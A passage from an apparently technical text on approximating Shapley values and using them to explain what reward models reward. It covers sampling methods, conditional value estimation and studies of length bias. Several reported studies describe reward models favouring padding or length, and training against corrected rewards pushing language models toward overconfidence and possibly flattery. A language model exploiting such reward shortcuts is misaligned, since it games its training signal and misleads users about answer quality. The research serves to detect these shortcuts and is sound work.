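The examples so far had two or three players, so we could score every coalition. A real answer may have dozens of sentences or hundreds of tokens, and each extra player doubles the number of coalitions. Analysts therefore usually score a sample of coalitions and estimate the shares from it.

The estimate can be wrong because the analyst sampled too few coalitions or too few replacements for the missing parts, or because the replacements came from a wrong model of the data. Drawing more samples reduces both sampling errors but doesn't correct a wrong model.

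### Scoring every coalition

An exact calculation scores all $2^n$ coalitions of $n$ players and applies Shapley's formula to each player. When the players are sentences, 3 sentences need 8 model calls, 12 need 4,096 and 20 need 1,048,576 if each coalition has one text, as under the baseline rule.

Some models allow a shortcut. The marginal shares of a linear probe's log-odds follow directly from its weights. For decision trees, Interventional TreeSHAP computes exact marginal shares in time proportional to the size of the trees and the number of background examples, as Chen and colleagues explain in their survey of estimation algorithms. A developer can use it on trees fitted to predict a reward from measured properties, such as length and politeness. No such shortcut exists for a large language model that reads text.

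### Sampling orders

Permutation sampling follows the definition of the Shapley value but uses only some of the orders:

1. Put the players in a random order.
2. Start from the empty text, add the players one at a time, and score the text after each addition.
3. Credit each player with the change in score when it arrived.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each player's credits.

The credits in each order add up to the full score minus the empty score, so the averages do too.

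With 300 tokens, each order needs 299 new scores, since every order shares the empty and full texts. Two hundred orders therefore take about 60,000 model calls. If the analyst uses the conditional rule and has a language model write ten versions of the missing text for each coalition, the total rises to about 600,000. At 100 texts a second, scoring then takes 100 minutes instead of 10. The language model would also have to write about 90 million tokens to explain one response, since half of the tokens are missing on average.

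Goldwasser and Hooker give the variance of a permutation estimate as the variance of the player's contribution across orders, divided by the number of orders $M$. If the contribution has standard deviation $s$, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{M}}$$

In the pasta answer, sentence B adds 1 point in half of the orders and nothing in the other half, so $s = 0.5$. The table shows the standard error for a player with that spread and the number of model calls for a text with 300 players.

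| Orders | Standard error | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.10 | 7,500 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 30,000 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 60,000 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 120,000 |
| 2,500 | 0.01 | 750,000 |

Halving the error takes four times as many calls. After 200 orders, a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.07 on either side of the estimate, so a token with a true share of 0.05 would be hard to tell from one with no effect.

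Sentence C adds half a point in every order, so a single order gives its share exactly. Adaptive sampling uses more calls for players whose contributions vary, but it has to estimate each player separately, which takes twice as many calls per contribution. In tests by Chen and colleagues, adaptive methods did best on a dataset with 280 features, but not on those with 10 or 79. The researchers suspected that many of the 280 features hardly mattered. When they added 100 useless features to the smallest dataset, the performance of adaptive methods fell least. Most tokens in a long response may be equally unimportant.

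A simpler improvement, called antithetic sampling, is to follow each random order with its reverse. In the pasta answer, the order A, B, C gives B a credit of 1 and C, B, A gives it 0, so the pair averages to the correct share of 0.5. Each pair gives the exact Shapley values whenever interactions involve no more than two players, because each player then arrives before its partner in one order and after it in the other. Chen and colleagues recommend the technique as easy and effective.

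Goldwasser and Hooker also reduce the noise by running the same coalitions through a simple approximation of the model, chosen so that they can calculate the approximation's Shapley values from a formula. If the sample overestimates a Shapley value for the approximation, it has probably overestimated the corresponding value for the real model too, so they subtract a proportionate amount. When the two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance falls by a fraction $\rho^2$, or 81% for a correlation of 0.9.

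At least one version of the method cut the variance by more than half on each of five datasets for logistic regression and neural networks. For random forests, whose outputs change in steps and are hard to approximate with a smooth function, the reduction was at most 24% on the four real datasets. The method uses gradients or the effect of changing each input by a large amount, such as one standard deviation, so it is easier to apply to a nonlinear probe than to text.

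### Fitting a sum to the scores

KernelSHAP is the weighted regression that Lundberg and Lee proposed. It draws coalitions at random, scores them, and finds the sum of shares that best fits the scores while matching the empty and full texts exactly. It draws a coalition $S$ with probability proportional to

$$w(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

For 12 sentences, the weights are as follows.

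| Sentences present | Number of coalitions | Weight of each | Proportion of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 11 | 24 | 0.0833 | 36% |
| 2 or 10 | 132 | 0.0083 | 20% |
| 3 or 9 | 440 | 0.0019 | 15% |
| 4 or 8 | 990 | 0.0007 | 12% |
| 5 or 7 | 1,584 | 0.0004 | 11% |
| 6 | 924 | 0.0003 | 6% |

More than a third of the sampled coalitions contain a single sentence or all but one. These coalitions come closest to isolating the effect of one sentence, but those with most of the text missing are also the most likely to look unnatural as answers.

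The regression uses every score to estimate each share. If the players don't interact, it recovers the shares exactly once it has enough different coalitions. If they do interact, its estimates have a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows. In tests by Chen and colleagues, pairing each coalition with its complement made KernelSHAP the most accurate method on the datasets with 10 and 79 features.

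The standard error no longer has a simple formula, but the analyst can estimate it by repeatedly resampling the scored coalitions with replacement and refitting the regression. The error can be large enough to change how the features rank. Goldwasser and Hooker repeatedly explained a neural network's credit decisions, using 1,000 coalitions each time. Between two runs on the same applicant, the features moved by a total of about 60 places in the ranking, or about 20 with the correction for sampling noise.

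For a monitor that reads thousands of transcripts a day, even a few hundred calls per transcript may be too many. FastSHAP trains a second neural network to predict all the shares in a single run, using the same regression as its training objective. Most of the computation then happens during training. But the second network makes its own errors, and sampling more coalitions for a transcript won't reveal them unless the analyst also computes that transcript's shares by another method.

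### Regression with a correction

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, combine regression with sampling. Their method fits a function $f$ to the scores of the sampled coalitions, choosing a type of function whose Shapley values are quick to compute. By linearity,

$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(f) + \phi_i(v - f)$$

The method computes $\phi_i(f)$ exactly and estimates only $\phi_i(v-f)$ by sampling. If $f$ fits well, the differences $v - f$ are small and so is the sampling error. $f$ can be an ensemble of decision trees, which can represent interactions that KernelSHAP's additive function cannot.

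Using the same coalitions to fit $f$ and to correct it would bias the estimate, because $f$ fits those coalitions better than it fits others. The researchers therefore divide the sample into ten parts. They fit $f$ to nine parts, use the tenth for the correction, and repeat until they have used each part for the correction once. The average of the ten results is unbiased.

In tests on eight tabular datasets with a budget of 40 model calls per feature, the tree version of the method had an average squared error 11 times lower than that of permutation sampling, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than that of Leverage SHAP, the best earlier method. The error itself, rather than its square, was about 3.3, 2.5 and 1.8 times lower.

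The gain depends on how well the trees fit. The tree version's squared error was about 280 times lower than Leverage SHAP's on one health dataset but about 50% higher on a real estate dataset. For datasets with 30 or more features, the researchers explained random forests because they could compute the true Shapley values for those models. Trees are naturally good at imitating a random forest and may be worse at imitating a reward model. With small budgets, the tree version was less accurate than KernelSHAP.

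At 40 calls per token, a 300-token response takes 12,000 calls. The experiments filled every gap from one fixed baseline, so each coalition had a single exact score. Random replacements would add noise to the scores used to fit the trees, and no regression can correct for replacements drawn from the wrong distribution.

### Owen values for nested text

Paragraphs contain sentences, and sentences contain tokens. Owen values use these groups to reduce the number of coalitions. Like Shapley values, they average a player's contributions over orders of arrival, but they include only orders in which the members of each group arrive together. To sample such an order, the analyst shuffles the paragraphs and then the sentences within each paragraph.

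If a response has four paragraphs of three sentences each, adding the sentences one paragraph at a time reduces the number of coalitions to score from 4,096 to 208, because every other paragraph is either complete or absent while one is being filled.

Owen values also prevent a phrase from gaining credit when the analyst splits it into more pieces. In the earlier example, where a monitor's log-odds rose by 6 only if "delete", "audit" and "log" all appeared, "audit log" received 4 points as two separate words. If the two words form a group, they receive 1.5 points each and "delete" receives 3. The group's total of 3 is the same as if "audit log" were a single player.

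An algorithm can split the text into halves, and each half again, until it reaches single tokens. An exact calculation for 256 tokens then takes 43,692 calls, which is fewer than sampling 200 random orders would take, and has no coalition sampling error. The analyst can save more calls by not splitting groups that have small shares, but may then miss a group in which one token adds 3 points and another subtracts 3.

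The result depends on where the splits fall. If a split groups "delete" with "audit" and leaves out "log", "log" receives 3 points and the other two receive 1.5 each. Grouping by sentence or phrase is therefore safer than halving the text without regard to grammar. SCAR, which turns Shapley values into training rewards, also uses Owen values to save computation.

### How many replacements per coalition

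Under the marginal and conditional rules, the value of a coalition is an average over many possible replacements, which the analyst estimates from a few. Suppose that the score varies with standard deviation $\tau$ between replacements for the same coalition, and that the analyst draws $K$ fresh replacements each time. A player's contribution is the difference between two such averages, so the standard error of its share satisfies

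$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{M}\Big(s^2 + \frac{2\tau^2}{K}\Big)$$

With $s = 0.5$ and $\tau = 1$, 200 orders with ten replacements per coalition give a standard error of 0.047. For the same number of model calls, 2,000 orders with one replacement per coalition give 0.034. If the analyst only wants the shares, it is therefore better to use a fixed number of model calls on more orders than on ten replacements per coalition. Goldwasser and Hooker drew a single replacement per coalition in their permutation experiments.

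Sampling more orders doesn't reduce the error that comes from using the same few replacements every time. Suppose a reward model's score is the standardized length of a response, and the analyst always takes replacement lengths from the same 25 randomly chosen responses. The average of those 25 lengths has a standard error of 0.2, and so does the marginal share of length, even if the analyst scores every coalition. A larger background collection reduces this error. When that would take too much compute, Chen and colleagues suggest clustering the data and choosing examples that cover it well.

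### Estimating the conditional value function

Under the marginal rule, replacements for the removed parts can come from any collection of real responses. The conditional rule is harder to apply because it needs a different distribution for each coalition, and the collection may contain no responses that match the kept parts.

One can accept near matches instead of exact ones. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the analyst might match a person who is 5.879 feet tall with everyone within 0.025 feet of that height. A wider range includes less similar people, while a narrower one leaves too few to average. With many features to match, either range may leave nobody. The resulting error depends on the size of the dataset and how similarity is defined, so sampling more coalitions doesn't reduce it.

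#### Gaussian and other parametric models

A parametric model assumes the features follow a distribution of a known form, such as the joint normal distribution in the example of length and bullet points. The analyst estimates its averages and correlations, and a formula gives the distribution of the missing features. This is fast and works well if the assumption is right.

In that example, the model predicted a length of 1.6 from the number of bullet points, which gave them a share of 0.8. If long lists tend to have short items, the true average length might be 1.2, and the share should then be 0.6. An analyst who assumes a normal distribution will still calculate 0.8, even after scoring every coalition exactly.

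#### Generative models and surrogates

A generative model learns from data how to fill in missing features, so the analyst doesn't have to specify the form of the distribution. This approach assumes that one model can learn the right distribution for every possible set of kept features. Chen and colleagues point out that this is hard to check because the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of features. Drawing more samples makes the average more precise, but it doesn't correct errors in the distribution the generator has learned. An analyst can reuse a good generator to explain many models trained on the same kind of data.

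A surrogate is a second network that predicts a model's score directly from a partly hidden input. To build one for a reward model, the developer hides random parts of many responses and trains the surrogate to predict the reward of each complete response from what remains. If three responses that look the same after masking have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, 2, which is the conditional value. The reward model stays unchanged, and the training needs no new human labels.

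Beechey and Şimşek (2025) explain in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* that the surrogate's training loss can't reach zero, because the visible parts don't determine the score. A developer who sees a high loss therefore can't easily tell whether the surrogate is poor or the hidden parts mattered a lot. Any systematic error in the surrogate's predictions carries over into the shares. Chen and colleagues nevertheless consider surrogates promising, because they need only one call per coalition and were more accurate than generative models in experiments by Frye and colleagues.

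#### Tabular foundation models

The most direct regression method trains a separate model for each coalition, which quickly takes a lot of computation. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) avoids this training by using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a table of examples as input and predicts new cases without further training. For each coalition, the researchers gave it only that coalition's features and had it predict the explained model's output.

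In simulations with eight features, TabPFN was the most accurate of the regression methods. Parametric models did better on normally distributed data, which matched their assumption exactly, but became less accurate when the researchers changed the distribution. On a dataset of shellfish measurements, TabPFN's error score was about 3% lower than the best earlier method's, and it ran in 4 minutes instead of about 12 hours. The times are only roughly comparable because TabPFN ran on a GPU and the other method on a CPU.

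TabPFN assumes that its synthetic training tables resemble the relationship it has to predict, and it was weaker when the explained model's output changed in steps. For a random forest trained on wine data, its error scores were between 0.129 and 0.145, compared with 0.071 for regression with random forests and 0.145 for treating the features as independent. These results look less favorable than the researchers' description of TabPFN as only marginally worse than tree-based methods in such cases.

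In the largest test, which had 14 features, an ensemble of eight TabPFN predictions took almost three days to explain 162 cases. Using a single prediction instead of eight took about 11 hours and was nearly as accurate. The method is practical when the features are a short list of measured properties, but not when they are the tokens of a response.

#### Language model infilling

For text, a language model can write the missing passages. This assumes that it writes them as the people or systems behind the background data would have.

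In the earlier example of a guard classifier that reacts only to the word "bomb", the language model used that word half the time after seeing a question about detonators, and the question received a share of 1.47. Suppose that real users who ask this question mention a bomb only a fifth of the time. The share should then be 0.57. Drawing ten thousand rewrites from the language model would give a very precise estimate of 1.47, which would still be wrong.

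Safety training could cause the opposite error. A language model that avoids harmful content may fill a gap in a dangerous message with something innocent, which makes the value of the remaining text too low. The prompt and sampling settings also affect the filled-in text. A low temperature, which makes the model favor its most probable words, produces less varied text than real users write.

Developers can test for some of these errors by hiding the same part of each of many real messages, having the language model replace it, and comparing the average score of the rewritten messages with that of the originals. If the model sampled from the true conditional distribution, the two averages would be equal apart from sampling error. A clear difference shows that the infilling is wrong, but the averages can also match when errors in different messages cancel out.

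### Confidence intervals for conditional importance

The standard errors above measure the error from sampling coalitions and, if the replacements are fresh, from sampling replacements. They don't include the error from estimating the data model on a limited number of examples. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) develops confidence intervals that include this error, but for a feature's importance across a whole dataset rather than its share of one score.

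This importance measures how much knowing a feature helps predict the model's output. For each coalition, Gnasso averages the squared difference between the actual score and the conditional value over the data, then applies Shapley's formula to the reduction in this average. Estimating the conditional value from a few replacements makes the squared difference too large on average, by the variance of the scores divided by the number of replacements. Gnasso removes this bias by splitting the replacements into two independent halves, computing the difference with each half, and multiplying the two differences.

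With 500 examples and independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true importance in 91% to 96% of simulations. Coverage fell when two features were strongly correlated, to 73% and 68% for the two features at a correlation of 0.9. In another simulation, with a correlation of 0.8, the same as between length and bullet points in our example, coverage was 77% and 70%.

With a larger dataset, the formula still underestimated how much the estimates varied. When features have a correlation of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends reporting their importance as a group or estimating the variance by resampling.

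Gnasso also tested a case where the data model was wrong. Two features tended to take extremely low values together, which the fitted Gaussian model could not represent, and coverage for them fell to 80% and 88%. A bound on this kind of error depends on how far the best available model of the dependence is from the true one, which the analyst doesn't know in practice. An interval can therefore be narrow but centered on the wrong value.

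### What common software does by default

Most software for tabular data uses the marginal rule unless the analyst chooses otherwise. Goldwasser and Hooker call marginal sampling the standard approach that SHAP popularized, and Gnasso reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP use it by default. In the SHAP package, this default applies only when the analyst supplies background data. Otherwise, the package uses path-dependent TreeSHAP, which follows both branches of a tree when a feature is absent and weights them by how many training examples went each way. This roughly approximates the conditional rule, so two analysts who both keep the default settings can use different rules if only one of them supplies background data.

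The shapr package computes conditional values and offers many of the estimators described above. Gnasso notes that it doesn't provide confidence intervals with established coverage for the importances it returns.

For text, the SHAP package normally computes Owen values over a hierarchy of tokens. It replaces absent tokens with the model's mask token, which is a baseline rule. Most reward models have no mask token, so the package inserts three dots instead. A reward model may treat those dots as hesitation or an unfinished answer, and their effect on the reward then becomes part of every token's share.

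## Explaining what a reward model rewards

Researchers have applied Shapley values to reward models in two ways. Some divide a score among the words of a response. Others measure properties of the response, such as its length, complexity or emotional tone, and divide a result among those properties. A reward model takes words as input, so an analyst can hide some of them and score the rest. It has no separate input for length, so an explanation in terms of length usually relies on a second model that has one.

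### Dividing a score among words

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models to predict preferences in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic with about 160,800 training comparisons. They then gave each model four extra inputs: the response's length, its toxicity score, whether it refused the request, and how similar in meaning it was to the prompt. The best model, a version of DeBERTa, ranked 72% of pairs correctly without these inputs and 83% with them.

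One published example gives Shapley values for the words in two answers to a user who says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The preferred answer suggests deep breaths or mindfulness, and the rejected one expresses gladness that the user enjoys drinking. In the preferred answer, "alcohol" received 0.72, "using" and "mindfulness" 0.29 each, "deep" and "breaths" 0.20 each, and "emotions" -0.15. In the rejected answer, "alcohol" received 0.14 and "drink" -0.14.

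Oprea and Bâra conclude that the model responds to supportive framing rather than to isolated keywords, but these numbers are weak evidence for that. The largest share belongs to a keyword, "alcohol", and a single share can't show whether its effect depends on the words around it. Rewriting the framing while keeping "alcohol" would test the claim directly.

Oprea and Bâra don't say which of the ten models they explained or how they filled in absent words. Their formula uses the reward for a set of features but doesn't define what the model receives when the other features are missing. In their results, the neighbouring words "using" and "mindfulness" have shares that match to four decimal places, as do "deep" and "breaths". This would happen if the software grouped the text and stopped before splitting those phrases. The SHAP package's default method for text, described earlier, can do this,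 but it is only a guess that they used it.

The missing detail matters more than usual because this model also receives the response's length as a number. If the software hid half the words but didn't change that number, the model scored half the response but received the length of the whole. If the software recalculated the length, each word's share includes its effect on the length input. The model also reads the prompt and the response together, and "alcohol" appears in both, so part of the 0.72 may be arbitrary if the prompt's words were also players.

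How the analyst handles absent words can determine whether word shares reveal a suspected length bias. Suppose a reward model gives 0.01 points per word and ignores everything else. If the analyst deletes absent words, each word of a 300-word answer receives a share of 0.01. The shares add up to 3 points, but no single word stands out. If the analyst instead replaces each absent word with a mask token, and the model counts masks as words, the text never gets shorter and every share is zero. The 3 points then appear only in the score of the fully masked text, which few people report.

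Oprea and Bâra compared their four extra inputs by adding them to the model, not by computing Shapley values. They measured accuracy by ROC-AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Adding all four inputs raised it from 0.74 to 0.84. Added one at a time, toxicity raised it by 0.06, similarity by 0.05, length by 0.03 and refusal by 0.02. These separate gains add up to 0.16, more than the joint gain of 0.10, so the inputs seem mainly to duplicate one another. The researchers instead attribute the joint gain to interactions between inputs that are weak on their own. Shapley values could divide the 0.10 among the inputs, but this would require the accuracy of all 16 combinations, and the paper reports six. The gain from adding length suggests that the original model had not made full use of length, but it doesn't show that the model rewarded it.

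### Dividing a prediction among properties

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, asked which comparisons reward models handle with general rules and which they memorize. For each of two preference datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, they trained 25 one-billion-parameter reward models on different samples of users. Each comparison was in the training data of 20 models but not the other five. They measured memorization as how much more reliably the 20 models ranked the comparison correctly than the other five did.

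They described each response with 84 properties, including nine for length and complexity, 28 for emotion and four for politeness. They also used information that came with the datasets, such as which language model wrote the response. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's values from the preferred response's. They trained a small neural network to use these differences to predict how reliably the reward models ranked the pair, then applied SHAP to that network.

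The Shapley values therefore explain a network that predicts how often reward models get a comparison right, rather than a reward model or even a second model fitted to its scores.

On PRISM comparisons outside the training data, length and complexity together had an average share of 0.36, ignoring sign. Only the identity of the language model that wrote the response had a larger share (0.44), while emotion (0.14) and politeness (0.05) had much smaller ones. On comparisons from the training data, the share for length and complexity was only 0.15. The reward models tended to rank new pairs correctly when the preferred response was longer and more complex, and had to memorize the pairs that broke this pattern. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models rely too heavily on a rule that longer is better.

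A positive share for length means only that a pair is easier to rank when the preferred response is longer. A reward model that gives higher scores to long answers would produce this result. A model that scores quality accurately would also produce it if long preferred responses tend to be much better than the rejected ones, while short preferred responses are only slightly better. Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that their results are associations, not causal estimates of how the reward models work.

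The reward models never received some of the properties, such as users' education level. In Community Alignment, the models did much worse on unseen comparisons from users with at most a secondary education, and the network gave this property a large role. Almost all of those users had joined in a second round of recruitment, so the property may mostly reflect how the dataset's creators collected it.

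The network explained 52% of the variation in how reliably the models ranked unseen comparisons in PRISM, and 38% in Community Alignment. Its shares describe only the variation it could predict. It is also unclear whether the marginal or the conditional rule produced them. Verhoeven and colleagues call their values conditional, but they don't name the algorithm, and they set aside 1,000 pairs "for perturbation". Most SHAP software uses a set like this to apply the marginal rule.

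### What a second model changes

A developer could fit the second model to the reward model's scores instead, which would bring the explanation closer to the reward model. How close depends on the rule. Let $Z$ be the measured properties of a random response and $r$ its reward. The best possible second model predicts the average reward for each set of properties, $m(Z) = \mathbb{E}[r \mid Z]$. For any coalition $S$,

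$$\mathbb{E}\big[m(Z) \mid Z_S\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r \mid Z_S\big]$$

because averaging the averages over the absent properties gives the overall average. The left side is the conditional value for the second model, and the right side is the average reward of real responses that share the properties in $S$. Under the conditional rule, then, a perfect second model changes nothing. Its shares correctly describe which properties go with high rewards.

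The marginal rule has no such guarantee. Its main attraction was that it shows which inputs a model uses, but here it shows which inputs the second model uses. Suppose the reward model scores only length, as in the earlier example, and the developer's table lists bullet points but not length. If length and the number of bullet points have a correlation of 0.8, the best second model predicts a score of 0.8 times the standardized number of bullet points. It explains 64% of the variation in scores, a better fit than Verhoeven and colleagues achieved on unseen comparisons. For a response with a bullet count two standard deviations above average, both rules give bullet points 1.6 points, although the reward model ignores them. The marginal rule no longer prevents this mistake, because the second model does use bullet points.

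A second model can also misrepresent the reward model when length is in the table. If two properties are nearly interchangeable, training may produce a second model that relies on either one, or on a mixture, with almost the same accuracy. That model may weight the two properties differently from the reward model.

### When length, formatting and detail occur together

Long answers usually contain more headings, bullet points and facts. Conditional attribution gives each of these properties, including length, credit for the others, so a high share for detail could come from a model that rewards facts, length or headings. Labelers may also have preferred all three, in which case the preference data doesn't separate them either.

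The marginal rule instead produces odd combinations, such as a 40-word answer with 12 headings and nine worked examples. Nobody can write that answer, so the reward model can't score it. The second model can, because its input is a row of numbers rather than a text, but its training data contained no such row.

For example, in the PRISM results, the number of distinct words had an average share of 0.16 on unseen comparisons, while the total number of words and word pieces and the number of sentences each had 0.07. All three largely measure length, but length seems less than half as important when judged by the total count as when judged by distinct words.

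Verhoeven and colleagues dealt with this by adding up the shares of related properties within each pair before averaging. The separate averages for the eight complexity measures in their table add up to about 0.52, but the group's average is 0.36 because some shares have opposite signs and partly cancel. The group figure is easier to interpret, but adding shares afterwards doesn't remove the effect of listing one property several times, as the earlier example of duplicated bullet counts showed.

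### Correcting one of several shortcuts

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the other shortcuts when a developer removes a length bias. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model against a strong reward model, subtracting a penalty from the reward for every token. They tried three penalty sizes, including zero, with four training runs for each.

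With the largest penalty, the average response fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a worse guide to whether its answers were right. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, where it has to write its own answers, fell from 56% to 41%. None of these changes happened in the runs without a penalty, so the penalty was responsible. Lamparth and colleagues call this effect reward bias substitution, in which training against the corrected reward shifts the language model towards another shortcut correlated with the first.

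Hedging is the likely link. Phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" make an answer longer, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher.

For example, suppose length and confidence are standardized and jointly normal, with a correlation of -0.5 in the language model's responses, and the original reward is their sum. With the training objective described earlier and $\beta = 1$, training moves the average of each property by its covariance with the reward. The last column gives confidence's conditional share for a response of average length that is one standard deviation more confident than average.

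| Reward | Change in length | Change in confidence | Marginal share of confidence | Conditional share of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| length + confidence | +0.5 | +0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| confidence | -0.5 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| confidence - length | -1.5 | +1.5 | 1 | 1.25 |

Removing length from the reward doubles the shift towards confidence, and penalizing length triples it. The marginal share of confidence stays at 1 because confidence enters the reward formula the same way in every row. The conditional share rises because it accounts for the correlation, but it indicates the larger shift only if the background data has the same correlation as the language model's responses.

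Lamparth and colleagues prove that the problem is general. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test data, but different starting language models. The correction works in one case, and in another it helps but also shifts a second property. In the other two, it causes a harmful substitution or removes something useful. Any score computed from the test data is the same in all four cases, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response. Shapley values can't separate the cases either, under any rule, because the reward model and the data are identical. To tell the cases apart, the developer has to look at what the language model writes after training.

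Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough to rule out a substitution. They also studied 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, so a length penalty might encourage flattery as well as confidence. In the training experiment, however, flattery didn't change significantly.

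### Editing whole responses

An analyst can also rewrite a response and see how its score changes. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues presented a method of this kind, called contrastive explanations, at ICLR 2025. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says the method starts from a fixed list of attributes, such as correctness, clarity and informativeness. It says the method then changes a response along one attribute at a time and records whether the reward model's preference changes.

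RewardExplainer is a language model that reads two responses and proposes, in a sentence, why the reward model scored one higher than the other, rather than choosing from a fixed list. He et al. first trained it on explanations written by GPT-4o, then had it propose several explanations for each pair and tested them on the reward model. Another language model added the proposed behavior to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, the first edit should raise the response's score and the second should lower it. Further training favored explanations that passed both tests.

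He and colleagues evaluated the method on three reward models, with 300 new pairs and three explanations per pair. Between 38% and 48% of RewardExplainer's explanations passed both tests, depending on its version and the reward model. The pass rate was 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without the extra training and 19% to 23% for contrastive explanations. The comparison with contrastive explanations is not entirely fair, because the researchers adapted that older method by asking GPT-4o to pick three attributes from the method's list for each pair. Because more than half of RewardExplainer's explanations failed at least one test, a developer should check each explanation before acting on it.

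One example shows what edits reveal and what they leave out. A user asks whether a MacBook has three or four legs. An answer explaining that it is a laptop and has no legs scores 3.6, while an answer saying that it typically has four scores -3.1. RewardExplainer produced three candidate behaviors, and all three passed both tests.

| Proposed behavior | Change when added to the worse answer | Change when removed from the better answer |
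|---|---|---|
| Explains what the object is before answering | +1.5 | -2.3 |
| Clarifies the context to avoid misunderstanding | +5.6 | -0.3 |
| Describes the object's physical structure | +5.7 | -0.7 |
| Total | +12.8 | -3.3 |

The two answers differ by 6.7 points, but the additions add up to almost twice that and the removals to about half. The additions probably overlap, since describing a laptop correctly makes it hard to also claim that it has legs. Shapley values would divide the 6.7 points exactly, counting any overlap once. Computing them would take eight versions of the answer, one for each combination of the three behaviors.

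Edits have some advantages over Shapley values. They test the reward model on readable text, so nobody has to fit a second model or interpret a score for a scrambled passage. They also show what happens if a writer makes a particular change, which is useful in practice. An open-ended method can also find behaviors that nobody thought to measure. From 50 pairs scored by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six possible shortcuts. One was padding, such as following "You can expect around 70% accuracy" with a sentence that repeats it in other words.

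However, a separate analysis grouped a large collection of explanations into themes and found that RM-Mistral-7B favors direct answers without unnecessary commentary. Both findings could be right for different prompts, but a list of sentences doesn't show how often each sentence applies or how much it contributes. Shapley values averaged over many responses would at least measure the contributions, though only for properties on the list.

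An edit can also change more than its label describes. In another example, the question is why cattle can fly, and the weaker answer muddles the point by mentioning their wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. He et al. describe the edit as answering directly before giving context, but it also made the answer more accurate.

He and colleagues then retrained the reward models on pairs in which the worse response contained one of the shortcuts. RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on a test of resistance to such shortcuts rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, while the same amount of ordinary training data raised it to 76.2%. The test used a fixed set of responses, and the researchers did not train a language model against the corrected reward models, so the improvement doesn't rule out the substitution of one shortcut for another.

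### A procedure for a suspected length bias

Suppose a developer suspects that a reward model favors long answers. The following steps combine Shapley values with edited text.

1. **Compare responses to the same prompt.** Explain the difference between their scores, so that arbitrary differences between prompts cancel. Lamparth and colleagues show what can happen otherwise. They re-examined a published correction that reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled all prompts. Within individual prompts, the four most modern reward models all ended up favoring shorter answers, three of them more strongly than they had favored either direction before.

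2. **Group the related properties.** Put words, characters and sentences in a length group, bullet points and headings in a formatting group, and facts and examples in a detail group. Treat each group as one player. With only three players, there is no need to sample coalitions.

3. **Compute the shares under both rules.** For the conditional rule, predict the score difference from each combination of groups, which takes seven regressions. For the marginal rule, fit one model to all three groups and mix the groups' values from different pairs. Then refit that model several times with different settings. If its accuracy stays the same but the marginal shares move between length and formatting, the data can't separate the two. A high conditional share for length combined with a low marginal share suggests that length only accompanies what the reward model likes, but the second model may have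 picked the wrong property, so this is a reason to test further, not a verdict.

4. **Edit length and formatting separately.** For a few hundred prompts, write four versions of the same answer, short or long and plain or bulleted, without adding or removing facts. Suppose the average scores are as follows.

| | Plain | Bulleted |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Long | 2.2 | 2.9 |

Length adds 1.2 points to plain answers and 1.8 to bulleted ones, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.5. Bullet points add 0.1 to short answers and 0.7 to long ones, for a Shapley value of 0.4. The two values add up to the full difference of 1.9. Every score comes from a text that someone could have written. The table also shows that bullet points matter mainly in long answers, which the Shapley values alone would hide. Measuring the effect of detail requires separate edits, such as replacing a vague sentence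 with a specific one of the same length.

5. **Check whether length can outweigh correctness.** Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, provide a good model for this test. For school mathematics questions, they collected a correct answer of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 words and a padded correct one of about 477 words. They measured how often a reward model preferred each correct answer to the incorrect one. Without a length bias, the two rates should be equal. An older DeBERTa reward model, the same one that Oprea and Bâra started from for their best result, did no better than chance with the concise answers but usually chose the padded ones. Several newer reward models had the opposite problem and were more likely to reject a correct answer once it was padded. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove the old bias caused the new one.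 A developer should therefore test for a bias in both directions. With 400 questions, a rate near 70% has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, which is enough to detect a large gap.

6. **After any correction, look at what training produces.** Train a language model against the corrected reward model, or have one write many responses and keep the highest-scoring. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two different starting models and measuring length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. The new responses can then join the background data for another round of attribution, since they contain whatever combinations of properties the corrected reward model now favors.

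## Using Shapley values as training rewards

Some researchers use Shapley values to train language models rather than to inspect reward models. They divide the reward model's score among the parts of a response and reward the language model for each part separately. The language model learns from these shares, so errors in them affect its training as well as misleading readers.

### One score for hundreds of choices

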